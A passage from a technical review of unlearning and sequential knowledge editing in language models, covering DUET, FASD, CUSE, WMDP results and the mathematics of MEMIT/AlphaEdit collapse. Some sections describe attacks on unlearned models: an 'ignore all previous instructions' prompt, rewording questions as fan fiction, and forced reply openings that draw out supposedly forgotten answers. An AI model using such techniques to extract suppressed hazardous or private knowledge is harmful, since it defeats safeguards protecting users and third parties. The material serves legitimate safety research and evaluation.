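$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DUET}} = \sum_{x}\ \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} \ell\big(g_\theta^i(x) - g_T^i(c, x)\big), \qquad \ell(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 & |d| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|d| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta) & |d| > \delta \end{cases}$$

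where $c$ is the instruction. For each question $x$, the sum covers the $K = 1{,}000$ tokens with the highest logits in the teacher. The function $\ell$ is the *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones. With $\delta = 1$, a difference of 6 costs 5.5, whereas a simple squared loss would give 18. A few extreme logits therefore can't dominate the training.

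The first token largely determines what kind of reply follows. For one Harry Potter question, the most likely first tokens were parts of an answer before unlearning, but included "None" and "Unfortunately" afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues trained on whole replies instead, the model forgot roughly as much, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.5% to 55.9%.

Training requires no correct answers or written refusals. Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about Harry Potter and a similar set of unrelated questions, about 2,200 tokens in total, compared with about 1.4 million in the books. The same loss applies to both sets because the teacher should still answer the unrelated questions despite its instruction.

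In the results below, the forget column shows a word-overlap score (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 100) on 500 questions about the books. The retain column shows the same score on unrelated questions. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and FLAT trains the model towards a refusal and away from the true answer.

| Method | Forget | Retain | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Prompted teacher | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
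| Gradient ascent on questions and answers | 0.0 | 75.8 | 36.5 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| SimNPO | 21.4 | 43.1 | 60.4 |
| FLAT | 0.6 | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| Training on written refusals | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |

DUET came close to its teacher in every column. FLAT and gradient ascent lowered the forget score further but damaged other knowledge. (Elsewhere in the paper, DUET's forget score is 4.9 or 6.1, so small differences mean little.)

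Part of the drop may reflect a change of style. When the teacher was told only to shorten its answers, the student's forget score still fell from 40.0 to 27.6, though the instruction had nothing to do with Harry Potter. A very general instruction to refuse all questions also worked badly, leaving a forget score of 25.6 and reducing the retain score to 50.5.

Zhong and colleagues attribute DUET's lead over refusal training to the richer information in the teacher's logits. Their test with different values of $K$ only partly supports this. With a single logit per question, the forget score was 5.7, about the same as with 1,000. The additional logits mainly protected other knowledge, raising the retain score from 63.2 to 76.3. Something else must therefore explain why written refusals had so little effect, possibly the strength of the training. At a third of its usual learning rate, DUET's forget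 score was still 24.8.

DUET also forgot less in other models. The forget score fell from 50.4 to 24.6 in Mistral-7B and from 31.9 to 16.7 in Qwen2.5-3B.

### DUET on hazardous knowledge

WMDP is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Zhong and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 200 questions for each of two subsets, biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.4% on biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% on cybersecurity. Random guessing would score 25% on either subset. MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 58.1% to about 60.6%.

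The closest competitor was RMU, which pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text in a random direction. With retain data, it reached 31.9% and 26.9%, and its MMLU scores were about 3 points lower than DUET's. Training on written refusals again had almost no effect.

The cybersecurity teacher's instruction was much broader than the Harry Potter teacher's. It was to refuse all questions about computer security, using an exact sentence given in the prompt. The target was therefore close to a stock refusal, and a student that copied it well would also refuse harmless questions about protecting a network. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so this loss would barely change the score.

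### DUET's own robustness tests

Zhong and colleagues first added a prompt that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. The prompted teacher's forget score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost that of the original model, while DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This confirms that the behaviour no longer depends on the instruction. However, the test is easy for DUET because the trained model had no instruction to ignore.

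DUET worked less well when the format changed. When the model had to continue a passage about Harry Potter instead of answering a question, the forget score was 7.1, compared with 26.5 for the original model, but the retain score fell from 65.8 to 55.3. Training on passages to continue, with a suitable instruction for the teacher, improved the two scores to 1.6 and 67.2. It therefore helps to know in advance which format people will use.

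In the most revealing test, Zhong and colleagues reworded 100 forget questions as requests for education or fan fiction, asked each one ten times, and had another language model judge whether the reply revealed the answer. It did in 35.6% of cases after DUET, 37.5% after FLAT, 39.8% after gradient ascent and 43.9% after SimNPO. They give no figure for the original model, and the judge may have counted some harmless replies as revealing the answer. Even so, DUET's lead over the other methods nearly disappeared, and a large share of the requests apparently still drew out the answer.

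These requests still let the model choose its first token. DUET trains only that token, so a reply that someone else has started would bypass the trained position. DUET's tests do not include such forced openings, which caused leaks in the stock-refusal model that Scholten and colleagues tested.

### A teacher that completes the answer

Methods that train on whole drafts have a related problem. The prompted teacher still has the answer in its weights. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that the teacher tends to complete an answer once the draft contains part of it. Suppose the model should forget a person called Jasper Norwood. Early in training, the student may still write "The person's name is Jasper". The teacher has been told that the name is unavailable, but after "Jasper" the most natural next token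 is "Norwood", so the student would learn the surname from the teacher.

Their remedy masks the answer before the student sees the teacher's probabilities:

$$\tilde p_T(v) = \frac{p_T(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \notin B]}{\sum_{u \notin B} p_T(u)}$$

The set $B$ holds the blocked tokens. It always includes the first token of the name and of any alias, and it includes a later token only if the draft already contains the tokens before it. "Norwood" is blocked after "Jasper" but allowed elsewhere. If the teacher assigns "Norwood" a probability of 0.7 after "Jasper", the mask sets it to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities from a total of 0.3 to 1.

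The method, called FASD, also applies the NPO loss directly to the tokens of the name, which makes them less likely whatever the student writes in its drafts. For questions in the retain set, a second teacher has the correct answer in its prompt, so that the student doesn't learn to refuse everything.

*CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses two teacher prompts. One tells the teacher not to disclose, confirm or reconstruct the information to be forgotten. The other, used for the retain set, asks for accurate, informative answers without needless refusals. CUSE and FASD are for models that take images as well as text. Such a model might have to forget who is in a photo but still describe the person's clothes.

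To separate the two, CUSE gives each token of a draft its own weight. It replaces the face in the photo and any identifying text in the question, then checks how much less likely each token becomes in the original model:

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{P_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_0(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability the original model assigns to the token, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the altered one. A name becomes much less likely when the face changes, so it receives a large weight, while the probability of "jacket" hardly changes, so that word receives a small one. On MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people with photos and biographies, Ding and colleagues report a 33.6% reduction in word overlap on the forget set, with 1.2% more overlap on the retain set than the strongest competing method.

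CUSE's loss contains no mask. Its weights are largest at the tokens that identify the person, where a leaking teacher would do the most harm. If the teacher completes a half-written name, the weighting could train the student more strongly to do the same.

### Why matching the teacher does not show erasure

Masking keeps the student from relearning the answer from the teacher, but it doesn't remove what the student already has. The teacher has the same weights as the original model, and those weights still hold the fact even though they produce a refusal when prompted to refuse. A student could therefore match the teacher perfectly either by losing the fact or by keeping it and learning to act as if the instruction were always there. The loss would be zero in both cases, so a low loss doesn't show whether the fact has been removed.

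Model editing has the same limitation, but it matters less there because the main goal is to get the new answer. The old answer can remain in the weights as long as the model doesn't go back to giving it. When the information is private or dangerous, the purpose of unlearning is to remove it from the weights rather than suppress it.

Chen and colleagues tested the difference by removing parts of FASD. They had Qwen3-VL-8B forget 5% of the invented people in MLLMU-Bench. In the forced-choice test, the model had to pick one of four options and could not refuse, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini assigned the refusal score, which measures how well the model admits that the information is unavailable. The best score is 5.

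| Version | Forced choice (%) | Refusal score | Accuracy on retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8 | 4.42 | 62.3 |
| Without direct suppression of the answer | 50.0 | 4.10 | 49.2 |
| Without the refusal teacher | 58.3 | 1.09 | 60.2 |
| Without masking | 21.7 | 4.50 | 57.0 |

Without direct suppression, the model refused almost as well as with the full method, yet it still picked the correct answer half the time. This is good evidence that a student can copy refusals while keeping much of the knowledge. Direct suppression without a refusal teacher did no better at forgetting, so the two parts apparently work only in combination.

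The evidence for masking is weaker, because both 21.7% and 15.8% are below chance, and a model that avoids the correct option does not know less than one that guesses. Masking did help in the ordinary multiple-choice test, where it lowered accuracy on the forget set from 16.7% to 5.0%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the full method by moving each answer through all four positions. Forced-choice accuracy was 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the benchmark's separate test set about the forgotten people, which FASD did not use in training, the model still chose the correct option in 40.0% of cases, compared with 60.8% before unlearning. Word overlap in its open-ended answers fell only from 0.354 to 0.329.

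## Mathematical analysis of long edit sequences

HPSE, the self-editing method that trains on whole passages, lost most of its accuracy after 50 edits in a row. Locate-and-edit methods also degrade over long sequences, but they are easier to analyse because every edit adds a known matrix to the weights. Researchers can therefore write the total change after thousands of edits as a sum of these matrices and study how large it becomes.

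Suppose an edit to Michael Jordan's sport has the key $k_1$ and the value error $r_1$. If another key $q$ enters the same matrix, its output shifts by $(k_1^{\top}M_1^{-1}q)\,r_1$, where $M_1$ is the matrix that the editor inverts. This shift is tiny for a single edit. After $t$ edits, the output for $q$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\,(k_i^{\top}M_i^{-1}q)\,r_i$$

The sum measures damage to old knowledge if $q$ belongs to an ordinary fact, or to an earlier edit if $q$ belongs to that edit. The shifts partly cancel when the value errors point in different directions and add up when they point the same way. Unlearning may be closer to the case where they add up, because every edit pushes the output towards much the same refusal.

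### Three update rules

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues group editors by how they treat earlier edits. In the rules below, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and target value of edit $t$, and $W_{t-1}$ is the matrix just before that edit. $C_0$ is MEMIT's summary of the keys to preserve, including their weight relative to new facts.

*History-agnostic* editing repeats the ordinary MEMIT calculation for each new fact:

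$$W_t = W_{t-1} + e_t\,k_t^{\top}\,(C_0 + k_tk_t^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad e_t = v_t - W_{t-1}k_t$$

$C_0$ comes from ordinary text, so nothing in this formula protects the edits made before.

*History-regularised* editing adds the earlier keys to the matrix that the editor inverts:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + e_t\,k_t^{\top}A_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^{\top}$$

The inverse now shrinks the change in directions that earlier edits used. *Consecutive Batch Model Editing with HooK Layers* (2024) already included earlier keys in its objective, and AlphaEdit later made this standard.

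*Batch-equivalent* editing gives, after every step, the matrix that one batch edit of all $t$ facts would have produced:

$$W_t = W_0 + \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\,k_i^{\top}\right)A_t^{-1}, \qquad r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$$

The value errors here are relative to the original weights $W_0$, while $e_t$ is relative to the current weights, and this difference explains much of the disagreement in this literature.

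### Deriving the batch-equivalent update

The batch formula seems to require all the edits at once, but two running sums are enough. Let $B_t = \sum r_ik_i^{\top}$, and let $\Delta_t = W_t - W_0$ be the total change so far. Then $\Delta_t = B_tA_t^{-1}$, or equivalently $B_t = \Delta_tA_t$. A new edit with key $k$ and value error $r$ adds one term to each sum:

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + kk^{\top}, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t + rk^{\top}$$

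Now replace $B_t$ with $\Delta_tA_t$, and $A_t$ with $A_{t+1} - kk^{\top}$:

$$B_{t+1} = \Delta_t(A_{t+1} - kk^{\top}) + rk^{\top} = \Delta_tA_{t+1} + (r - \Delta_tk)\,k^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $A_{t+1}^{-1}$ gives the update:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + (r - \Delta_tk)\,k^{\top}A_{t+1}^{-1}$$

Liu and colleagues reach the same result through the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a small change. The identity isn't necessary for the derivation, but it lets the editor avoid inverting a large matrix at every step. For one layer of Llama-3-8B, the editor stores about 0.8 GB for the inverse and 0.2 GB for the original weights, however many edits it makes.

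The term $\Delta_tk$ is what the earlier edits already contribute to the output for the new key. Subtracting it gives

$$r - \Delta_tk = v - W_0k - (W_t - W_0)k = v - W_tk$$

which is the value error on the current weights. The batch-equivalent update is therefore the history-regularised rule, provided that the editor measures each error on the current weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, had proved this equivalence about six months earlier for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

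Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat the two rules as different classes. Their formula covers both, with a coefficient on $\Delta_tk$ that is 1 for batch-equivalent editing and 0 for history-regularised editing. Leaving out $\Delta_tk$ makes the editor repeat earlier corrections if the error is computed from the original weights, but the term is not needed if the error is computed from the current weights. AlphaEdit's published formula uses the current weights, so in theory it already reproduces its own batch solution. Any gap between AlphaEdit and batch editing in practice must come from how the editor chooses its targets, how it spreads edits over layers, or rounding.

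Wang and colleagues also give a method for other objectives. It solves the batch problem for the first $t-1$ edits and again for the first $t$, then applies the difference between the two solutions as edit $t$. They prove that this difference solves a corresponding sequential problem for least-squares objectives with any convex penalty on the size of the change.

### Two edits worked by hand

A one-row matrix is enough to show how the rules differ. Let the original weights be $(0, 0)$, let $C_0$ be the identity matrix, and give old and new facts a weight of 1. Edit 1 has the key $(1, 0)$ and the wanted value 1. Edit 2 has the key $(1, 1)$ and the wanted value 0.

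For edit 1, the value error is 1 and the matrix to invert is $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. All three rules move the weights to $(0.5, 0)$. The output for the first key is then 0.5, halfway between the old value and the new one.

The weights $(0.5, 0)$ return 0.5 for the second key, so the value error of edit 2 on the current weights is −0.5. The history-agnostic rule inverts $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, which gives

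$$(0.5,\ 0) - 0.5\,\left(\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac13,\ -\tfrac16\right)$$

The batch-equivalent rule inverts $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, which also contains the first key:

$$(0.5,\ 0) - 0.5\,(0.2,\ 0.4) = (0.4,\ -0.2)$$

This matches the batch solution, as one can check from $B_2 = (1, 0)$. The batch objective is the sum of the squared errors on both edits and the squared length of the weights, which represents damage to old knowledge. The table shows how each rule performs on this objective.

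| Rule | Weights after edit 2 | Output for key 1 (wanted 1) | Output for key 2 (wanted 0) | Batch objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | (1/3, −1/6) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.611 |
| History-regularised, error on original weights | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.750 |
| History-regularised, error on current weights | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.600 |
| Batch-equivalent | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.600 |

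The history-agnostic rule fits the latest edit slightly better and the earlier one worse. The second row shows the effect of an outdated error. The original weights already returned the target of 0 for the second key, so the editor computes an error of zero, even though edit 1 has since raised that output to 0.5.

The rules give different weights only because the keys overlap. If the second key were $(0, 1)$, they would all give the same weights. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of a method called HSE for assuming that all edit keys are orthogonal. When $C_0$ is the identity, as here, that assumption removes all the interference.

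### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit changes the weights only in directions that the preserved keys don't use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, find these directions from $K_0K_0^{\top}$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the preserved keys use it. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, collects them in a matrix $\hat U$, and forms the projection $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$. For any change $\Delta$,

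$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

because $P$ removes the part of the change that the preserved keys would pick up. The equation would be exact if the cut-off were zero, but real eigenvalues rarely are.

The projection does not separate new edits from each other. Suppose keys have three components and the preserved keys use only the third, so the projection leaves the first two free. If the first two components of the new keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, they overlap as in the worked example, and the second edit disturbs the first.

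Fang and colleagues recognised this and added a separate term for earlier edits. With $K_p$ for the earlier keys, $k$ for the new one and $e$ for its value error on the current weights, the full update is

$$\Delta P = e\,k^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + kk^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

The term $K_pK_p^{\top}P$ makes this a history-regularised rule, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the changes small.

Wang and colleagues tested the projection without that term. The edited Llama-3 only had to keep the latest edit and its original knowledge, so forgetting earlier edits didn't count as a failure. The model still broke down. When prompted about the languages of the philologist Karl Lachmann, it produced a string of brackets and place names, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.562 to 0.014. When Wang and colleagues restored the terms for preserved keys that AlphaEdit treats as zero,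 the score was 0.548. They attribute the breakdown to the projection letting through a little of each change, which adds up over the sequence.

This is good evidence that the projection isn't enough by itself. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that it isn't the source of AlphaEdit's stability. They found that MEMIT without a projection performed about as well as AlphaEdit once it took account of earlier keys. But that comparison covered 2,000 edits in only 20 steps, so it is weak evidence about slow drift over thousands of separate updates.

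### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues measure growth by the *Frobenius norm* $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They assume that no key is longer than $C_k$ and no value error longer than $C_r$. They also assume that the keys cover every direction, so that the average of $kk^{\top}$ is at least $\alpha > 0$ whichever way one looks. With $\lambda_{\min}$ for the smallest eigenvalue of $C_0$, the bounds after $t$ edits are

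$$\begin{aligned}
\text{history-agnostic:}\quad & \|W_t\|_F \le \|W_0\|_F + \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\;t\\
\text{history-regularised:}\quad & \|W_t\|_F \le \|W_0\|_F + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t)\\
\text{batch-equivalent:}\quad & \|W_t\|_F \le \|W_0\|_F + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}
\end{aligned}$$

For a history-agnostic editor, $C_0$ sets the same limit on the size of every step, so the total can grow linearly with the number of edits. In a history-regularised editor, $A_t$ grows with the number of edits, so step $t$ can add at most a constant divided by $t$. The total therefore grows at most in proportion to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1t$, which is logarithmic in $t$. The batch solution is a single ratio whose numerator $B_t$ grows at most in proportion to $t$ and whose denominator $A_t$ grows at least that fast, so it stays bounded.

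Liu and colleagues use a case in which the matrix is a single number to show that these rates can't be improved. The original weight is 0, $C_0$ is 1, every edit has the key 1, and the value error is always 1. The table gives the resulting weight.

| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.49 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 1.00 |

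The growth in this case depends on the error staying at 1, which happens only if the editor keeps using the outdated error or the wanted value rises each time the weight does. If the wanted value stays at 1 and the editor measures its error on the current weight, the error shrinks as the weight approaches 1. The history-agnostic weight is then 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and never exceeds 1.

The logarithmic and constant bounds can apply to the same rule, because history-regularised editing with current errors is batch-equivalent, and this helps reconcile the two papers. The constant bound holds if every target lies within $C_r$ of what the *original* matrix returns. If targets only lie within $C_r$ of what the *current* matrix returns, they can drift, and the guarantee is logarithmic. Editors usually search for a target from the current model, so their targets can drift.

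The constant in these bounds may also be very large. AlphaEdit relies on directions that preserved keys hardly use, and only the edits can raise $\alpha$ in those directions. But a key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 components, so even 10,000 edits can't cover every direction. The bounds still hold when $\alpha$ is tiny, but they are too loose to predict when a model will fail.

The formulas also describe worst cases. Unrelated edits should partly cancel each other, so real growth can be much slower. But near collapse, growth can be faster than the formulas allow, because keys and value errors may grow along with the weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this caused the explosive growth they saw at that stage. The norm is also an imperfect measure of harm because it counts every entry equally, while a small change in a direction that many facts use can do more harm than a large change elsewhere.

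### Trimming the updates

Several methods keep the update rule but reduce each change before applying it. RECT sets the less important entries to zero, PRUNE limits large singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs), AdaEdit drops components with small singular values, and SPHERE projects the change away from the main directions of the weights.

Liu and colleagues assume that trimming never makes a change larger. The trimmed steps then add up to no more than the bound for the untrimmed ones, so each method has the same order of growth as the editor it trims. For example, halving every step of a history-agnostic editor halves the slope, but growth can still be linear. In their tests, trimming delayed collapse by a few hundred edits.

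Trimming also moves the weights away from the batch solution. Wang and colleagues correct for this by recording what each trim removed and taking it into account at the next edit. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the trimming operation, $\Delta_t$ for the change at step $t$ only and $E_0 = 0$, the procedure is

$$\Delta_t = (e_tk_t^{\top} - E_{t-1})A_t^{-1}, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + \mathcal{R}(\Delta_t), \qquad E_t = (\mathcal{R}(\Delta_t) - \Delta_t)A_t$$

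If trimming halves the first change in the earlier two-edit example, from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0.25, 0)$, the record is $E_1 = (-0.5, 0)$. For edit 2, the value error on the trimmed weights is −0.25, and the formula gives a change of $(0.15, -0.2)$. Adding this to $(0.25, 0)$ gives $(0.4, -0.2)$, the batch solution. Without the record, the weights would have reached only $(0.2, -0.1)$.

The last change is also trimmed, so the final weights can still differ from the batch solution by one trimming error, but the errors no longer accumulate. How much the correction matters depends on how much a method trims. Without it, RECT's success on rephrased prompts fell from 94.3% to 83.6%, while PRUNE's hardly changed.

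### Where exact equivalence breaks down

The proof requires the keys and wanted values to stay fixed. If the editor changes only one layer, the keys stay fixed because they depend on parts of the model that the edits don't change. MEMIT edits several layers, and each change alters the keys that reach the layers above, so the sums $A_t$ and $B_t$ for those layers contain outdated keys. Liu and colleagues restrict their guarantee to a single layer, or to several layers with independent objectives, and compute all keys and value errors from the original weights. Their main experiments also use independent objectives, so the versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit they test differ slightly from the standard ones.

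Fixed targets simplify the theorem but do not always produce the better editor. On one dataset, when the layers were allowed to depend on each other, 98.3% of 10,000 edits succeeded with targets from the current model, which break the assumption of fixed targets. The success rate was 88.8% with targets from the original model and 91.3% with batch editing.

A recursive formula also carries rounding errors forward. After 10,000 edits, the version that updates the inverse recursively had a success rate of 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for the batch solution. Recomputing the weights from $W_0$, $A_t$ and $B_t$ removed the gap.

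A more basic problem arises when a fact changes twice. Suppose that the first edit gives the key $(1, 0)$ the value 1, and a later edit gives the same key the value 0. The batch objective fits both pairs and gives an output of 1/3. The history-agnostic rule gives 0.25, which is closer to the new value, so exact equivalence makes the result worse here. Wang and colleagues solve this by removing the outdated pair before adding the new one, which brings the output to 0 in this case. The editor must store the old pair and detect that the two edits conflict, so the two running sums are no longer enough.

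Older evidence also counts against treating the batch solution as the ideal. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) tested MEMIT on Llama-3 with batches of up to 4,096 facts. Large batches had lower success on edited and rephrased prompts than a sequence of smaller ones, though they did better on neighbouring facts. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, because the batch solution minimises a particular sum of squared errors at one layer, and it has not been proved that minimising this sum gives the best language model.

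### Other explanations of collapse

*Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result differently, as the smallest change to the weights that satisfies a system of linear equations for all edits. Its method, SimIE, approximates this solution recursively under two assumptions. Guo and colleagues prove that if one assumption fails, the result is still either close to optimal or stable. If both fail, the editor has to trade one property for the other.

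In the two-edit example, the only weights that return 1 for the key $(1, 0)$ and 0 for $(1, 1)$ are $(1, -1)$, which are about three times as long as the batch solution. If the second key were $(1, 0.1)$, the exact solution would be $(1, -10)$, while the batch solution would be about $(0.33, -0.03)$. An editor that must satisfy every request exactly therefore needs very large weights when keys nearly coincide. Liu and colleagues add that SimIE's recursion uses the identity matrix in place of the preserved keys. It therefore protects all directions equally, whether or not the original knowledge uses them.

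A different account puts the blame on the targets. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, study a ROME-style update that makes the matrix return exactly the wanted value. With $C$ equal to the identity, they show that

$$\|W_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|^2 = \frac{\|v_n\|^2 - \|u_n\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

where $v_n$ is the new value that edit $n$ writes and $u_n$ is the value that the matrix returned before it. The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, the squared lengths of both values rose roughly in line with $\|W\|^2$, but the new value's rose faster. If $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the two slopes and $K$ is the typical size of $1/\|k\|^2$, each edit multiplies the squared norm by about

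$$R = 1 + K\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

plus a constant. Since $R$ is greater than 1, growth is exponential. Even with $R = 1.001$, the norm would be about 150 times its original size after 10,000 edits.

The exponential formula is compatible with the linear bound because the two rest on different assumptions. The linear bound assumes that the value errors are bounded, whereas in this account they grow with the weights. The exponential formula also depends on slopes fitted to measurements, so it holds only as long as those slopes do. This account also explains why limiting each update may not help, since small steps can still follow a target that keeps moving away.

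The remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales every new value to a typical length measured on the original model. Larger weights then no longer lead to larger targets, and the predicted norm stays bounded. The method increased the number of edits before collapse more than fourfold on average. This is better evidence that norm growth helps cause collapse than the usual observation that norms rise as models fail, because the researchers intervened on the targets and collapse came later. A history-regularised editor with anchored targets should also come close to meeting the condition for the constant bound, because neither the targets nor the original outputs could grow without limit.

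Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) name two causes in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*: growing norms and over-optimised targets. An editor over-optimises if it keeps adjusting a target after the model already gives the new answer, which makes the value error larger than the edit requires. Gupta and colleagues stop the search for a target early and add a penalty on the norm to the editing objective. Early stopping lowers $C_r$ in the bounds.

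Accounts based on singular values cover the shape of the matrix as well as its size. PRUNE's argument concerns the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. When it is high, a small disturbance can cause a large relative change in the output, so edits are more likely to affect other facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, also explain collapse in spectral terms and test their remedy on up to 20,000 edits. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), which introduced SPHERE, uses hyperspherical energy, a measure of how evenly the neurons' weight vectors spread over all directions. Editing failures consistently coincided with large swings in this energy, but this can't show which came first. Liu and colleagues also object that neither PRUNE's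 analysis nor SPHERE's follows the matrix over a whole sequence of edits.

*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure as noise. Irrelevant stored facts become active for a prompt, conflict with each other and distort the output. This is close to the sum of shifts at the start of this section, with $q$ as the prompt's key. The paper's method, DeltaEdit, reduces these conflicts by making new changes closer to orthogonal to earlier ones, so it targets the overlap between edits rather than their length.

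*More Edits, More Stable* analyses Lifelong Normalization, a component of several recent editors, and argues that early edits can help stabilise later ones. The history-regularised rule has a similar property. Every edit enlarges $A_t$, so a later edit of the same size changes the weights less.

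## Stress tests of long edit sequences and merged queries

We can't use the growth bounds to predict how many edits will break a particular model, but early experiments showed that long edit sequences can do so. In the 2022 MEMIT paper, ROME performed poorly when it was used to make 10,000 edits one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that models edited with ROME or MEMIT lose earlier edits and other abilities gradually at first, then suddenly. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced some of ROME's sudden collapses to irregularities in its code.

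Newer tests use more edits and newer models, and some editors can now handle tens of thousands of facts. But the tests define locality, and even "sequential", differently, so their main results are hard to compare. Unlike ordinary editing, unlearning can use the same refusal for many forget questions, so an editor can merge several questions into a single edit and shorten the sequence.

### How soon ROME and MEMIT fail

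Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found that on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME's scores for keeping earlier edits and for leaving other answers unchanged both fell to zero by the 25th edit. On GPT-J, both of MEMIT's scores stayed at 100% "through the recorded checkpoints". Singh concludes that weight editing is not inherently unstable when edits accumulate.

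Longer tests don't support this conclusion for standard MEMIT. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits one at a time to Llama3-8B-Instruct, using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after about 2,000 edits, with sharp drops in edit success and in accuracy on a sentiment test. Editors that, like standard MEMIT, ignore earlier edits typically degraded after a few hundred.

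These reports are compatible, because a method can pass a short test and fail a long one. The model seems to matter too. Meng and colleagues' own experiments with MEMIT mainly used GPT-J. In Li and colleagues' unlearning tests on Llama2-7B, just 20 refusal edits reduced MEMIT's retain score to 0.21. Spreading an edit over several layers and weighting old knowledge heavily apparently delay collapse, but for how long depends on the model.

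### Batch-equivalent editing over 10,000 edits

The batch-equivalent rule, which after every edit gives the same result as one large batch, did much better. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for the MEMIT version on Qwen3-8B, as percentages. Each group of three gives success on the edited prompt, success on rephrasings (which they call generality) and locality. The last column is accuracy on MMLU after the CounterFact edits.

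| Edits | CounterFact | ZsRE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 / 54.4 / 11.3 | 94.8 / 89.1 / 38.2 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 / 51.6 / 9.9 | 93.4 / 86.7 / 37.8 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 / 49.0 / 8.8 | 90.9 / 84.5 / 37.2 | 70.5 |

After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the model gives the new answer about 90% of the time when a question uses the edit's original wording, but about half the time when the question is reworded. Generality, the success rate on reworded questions, was already 54.4% after 1,000 edits, so this weakness appeared early. It is much smaller on ZsRE.

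On Llama3-8B, the unedited model's locality score is effectively 21.6%, so a score of 8.8% doesn't mean that the edits changed more than nine in ten unrelated answers. The 21.6% comes from SERAC, an editor that keeps its facts in a separate memory, in a test where none of its edits took effect. GRACE, which also leaves the weights unchanged, scored the same. The test probably compares each reply with an answer recorded in the dataset, which even the unedited model often doesn't give.

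On Llama3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit lost very little, scoring 20.8% after 10,000 edits. For Qwen3-8B, there is no comparable score from an untouched model, so the damage from the first 1,000 edits is unknown. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, its score fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, a loss of about a fifth of the unrelated answers the model still got right after 1,000 edits.

General ability held up better. Accuracy on MMLU fell by two points, and scores on three other language tests changed by at most three points. All these scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each test had 200 questions, so the drop on MMLU would be only four questions.

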